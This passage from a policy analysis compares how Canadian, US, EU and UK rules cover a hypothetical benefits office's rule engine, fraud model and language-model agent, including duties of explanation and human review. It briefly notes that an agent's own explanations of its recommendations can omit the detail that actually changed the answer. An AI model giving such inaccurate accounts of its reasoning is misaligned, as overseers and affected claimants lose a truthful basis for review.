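The AI Act exemption for improving completed human work also depends on the order of work. If the officer decides and the agent then writes up the decision, the agent is improving completed work. This agent produces the letter together with its recommendation, so the officer sees a complete refusal before deciding, and the exemption does not apply.

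### Which of the three systems each rule catches

None of the four sets of rules clearly covers all three systems. Canada's rules come closest because they clearly cover the fraud model and the agent, and they also cover the rule engine if officials used their own judgement to fill a gap in the law.

The American memorandum and the AI Act do not cover the rule engine, although it refuses 60 people without an officer's involvement. Data protection law clearly covers those refusals because it has no technology test. It may not cover the fraud model, whose score only sends a claim to a human investigator. That depends on how long the investigation takes and whether the claimant can manage without the money.

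The European Commission's draft is stricter on that point. It lists a nearly identical system as high-risk, even though a case handler takes over each flagged claim, because the flag itself can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension.

### Changing one fact at a time

Each row of the next table changes a single fact and leaves the rest of the case alone.

| Changed fact | Canada's directive | US high-impact category | EU AI Act | EU and UK data protection law | UK transparency standard |
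|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An officer signs every closure | No change | No change | No change | Closures go from probably in to unclear | No change |
| The agent is a general office assistant with the same permissions | No change | No change | Every answer depends on the vendor's documents | No change | Goes from in to unclear |
| The office is a local council | Everything goes out | Everything goes out, unless the office acts for a federal agency | No change | No change | Everything goes out |

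**The signature** changes the result only under data protection law, and only if the officer is meaningfully involved in each decision. An officer who signs all 80 closures in one batch is not. A real check would include whether the claimant received the request and had a good reason for the delay. At 15 minutes each, checking the 80 closures would take 20 hours for every 1,000 claims, far less time than reading the other 920 files. The AI Act column stays the same because adding a human does not change the agent's purpose.

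**The office assistant** changes the AI Act column most, because the Act classifies a system by the purpose its vendor states. The vendor carries the provider's duties if it markets the assistant for every kind of work, but the department carries them if the vendor has consistently ruled out benefit decisions.

The UK cell is unclear because *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* defines an algorithmic tool by the "specific problem" it addresses. At the start, when the record should be written, the department might deny that the assistant addresses a specific problem. That would be hard to deny after 1,000 disability claims.

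**The council** makes the largest difference, because Canada's directive covers only federal institutions and places no duties on a municipal benefits office. Bill C-36, tabled in June 2026 and now before Parliament, would not fill this gap, because it would replace Canada's private-sector privacy regime and so is aimed at companies. *SCITUS* (2026), which adapts an American AI risk framework to Canadian rules, describes the bill as introducing a statutory definition of "automated decision system" and duties to explain significant decisions.

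A British claimant would lose the published record but keep her data protection rights. The EU rules would apply as before, because the Commission interprets "public authorities" to include public administration at every level.

### Do the duties fit an agent?

Bringing the agent into scope is useful only if the department can then do what the rules require. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a Canadian institution deploying agents under the directive needs some way to apply the directive's conditions to them. The Government of Canada's November 2024 redraft of the directive is useful for identifying the difficulties because it shows what officials thought the duties should become.

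Notice is easy to give because the redraft would have the department tell clients that a system will make or assist the decision, which is true of every claim here.

Other duties are hard to apply to the agent. The redraft would require a department to validate that the data used to train a system is relevant, accurate and up to date. Staff can do this for the fraud model by checking the old claims it was trained on, but the agent's language model was trained on an enormous body of text that the supplier chose and the department will never see. The department can check the instructions it wrote and the documents it feeds in, but this would not validate the training data.

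The redraft would also have departments record every human override and use the record to correct problems. This department would record only nine overrides in 1,000 claims, partly because no officer sees the 80 closures and nobody opened the 200 files. The department would have to publish the number of files opened beside the number of overrides for either number to be very useful.

The redraft's rules on human involvement work better. Its impact levels take account of data as well as consequences, and its description of Level III mentions unstructured data, which would include the medical letters this agent reads. At that level, humans must review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and a human must make the final decision. If the agent were placed at Level III and a closure counts as a decision, the department would have to have an officer decide the 80 closures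 or stop them. It would also have to address the 200 unopened files.

### What counts as an explanation

The redraft would require the department to explain each refusal at Level II and above. The explanation would have to give "the reason or justification of the administrative decision" and describe how the system "came to the output it did". As an example of the second requirement, the drafters mentioned a description of "the decision tree, scoring or weights of certain factors".

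That illustration comes from a draft, and the text in force dates from 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's summary of that amendment lists greater transparency among the improvements but does not set out the explanation duty, so the draft alone is not enough to cite the decision tree as current law. *SCITUS* gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply, and that date has passed. Whether or not the illustration survived, the difficulty arises wherever a department has to explain how a system reached its output.

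The rule engine refused the claim because the recorded income of 1,950 was above the limit of 1,800. This explanation meets both demands, since it gives the legal reason and a complete account of how the software works. It also helps the claimant find the mistake in her recorded income, because she knows that she earns 1,650.

The fraud model is nearly as easy to explain. The department can tell her which facts raised her score and by how much, and that her score would have been 3% instead of 18% with a separate bank account. An official might have to explain what a weight is, but everything the department tells her is true.

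With a language model, meeting one of the two demands does not ensure meeting the other. The model usually has billions of weights, but none stands for "medical report" or "back injury", and the claimant would learn nothing from a list of them. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that kind of answer in its 2025 ruling on automated credit assessment.

An explanation written by the agent would be another output of the same model. It would probably be fluent, but experiments have shown that such explanations can leave out the detail that changed the answer. If a department copied it into a letter as an account of how the agent reached its recommendation, the department would be stating something it does not know.

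### What the department could truthfully say

Suppose the woman's doctor had a free appointment, so she sent a new report in time. The agent now recommends refusal and gives the reason that the evidence does not show she cannot work. The officer reads the summary and approves the refusal without opening the file.

The department can still tell her quite a lot. From the log, it knows which documents the agent opened, which databases it queried and what came back. It has the summary and the recommendation, and it knows what the officer did. It can also give a legal reason that she can check against her own papers. An honest letter might read:

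> "An AI agent read the documents in your file and recommended refusing your claim. An officer approved the recommendation after reading a half-page summary and did not open the file. The programme requires evidence that your condition keeps you from working. Your doctor's report does not say how long you can sit or stand."

The last two sentences justify the decision without any claim about what happened inside the model. If the report does say how long she can sit, she can point to the page. The second sentence describes how officers used the system's output, which the Canadian redraft also required. A department would be most tempted to leave that sentence out.

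The letter should not say that the agent "considered all the evidence", because the log shows only that the agent opened a document, which may not have affected the outcome. The department also cannot say that the agent gave the doctor's report more weight than the physiotherapist's unless it has tested this.

The Court of Justice suggested that it may be appropriate to tell a person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. For the fraud model, staff could work this out with one line of arithmetic. For the agent, they would have to change the file and run the agent again several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

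Suppose the physiotherapist's note mentions that the claimant looks after her grandson on Tuesdays. Staff run the original file 20 times, and the agent recommends refusal in 18 runs. They delete the sentence about the grandson and run the file another 20 times, and the agent recommends refusal in six. That sentence probably mattered a great deal, though neither the summary nor the agent's own explanation mentioned it. The department can truthfully tell her this as a measured result.

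The method finds only the influences that someone thinks to test, and it works only if the department still has access to the version of the model that handled the claim. On the unchanged file, the agent recommended approval in two of 20 runs, so two people with identical files could get different recommendations, which would not happen with a rule engine.

Testing all 300 proposed refusals would take 36,000 runs, with 20 runs of each original file and 20 for each of five passages. If 30 people appeal and the department tests only their files, it would need 3,600 runs, and the results would arrive when someone can use them.

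The AI Act's wording suits a language model better than the Canadian redraft does. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system's output obtain an explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the decision's main elements. The department can describe the agent's role from its log without explaining the model's inner workings. The right also covers all 291 refusals, including those where an officer read the file, because the decision need not be solely automated. But the right depends on the high-risk classification, so in practice a refused applicant cannot use it before December 2027.

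Until then, an EU claimant has the GDPR's explanation rights if the refusal of her claim counts as solely automated. In the United States, the current memorandum no longer requires agencies to tell people individually that AI contributed to a decision against them. An American claimant could receive only the last two sentences of the honest letter and never learn that an agent was involved or that the officer had not opened her file.
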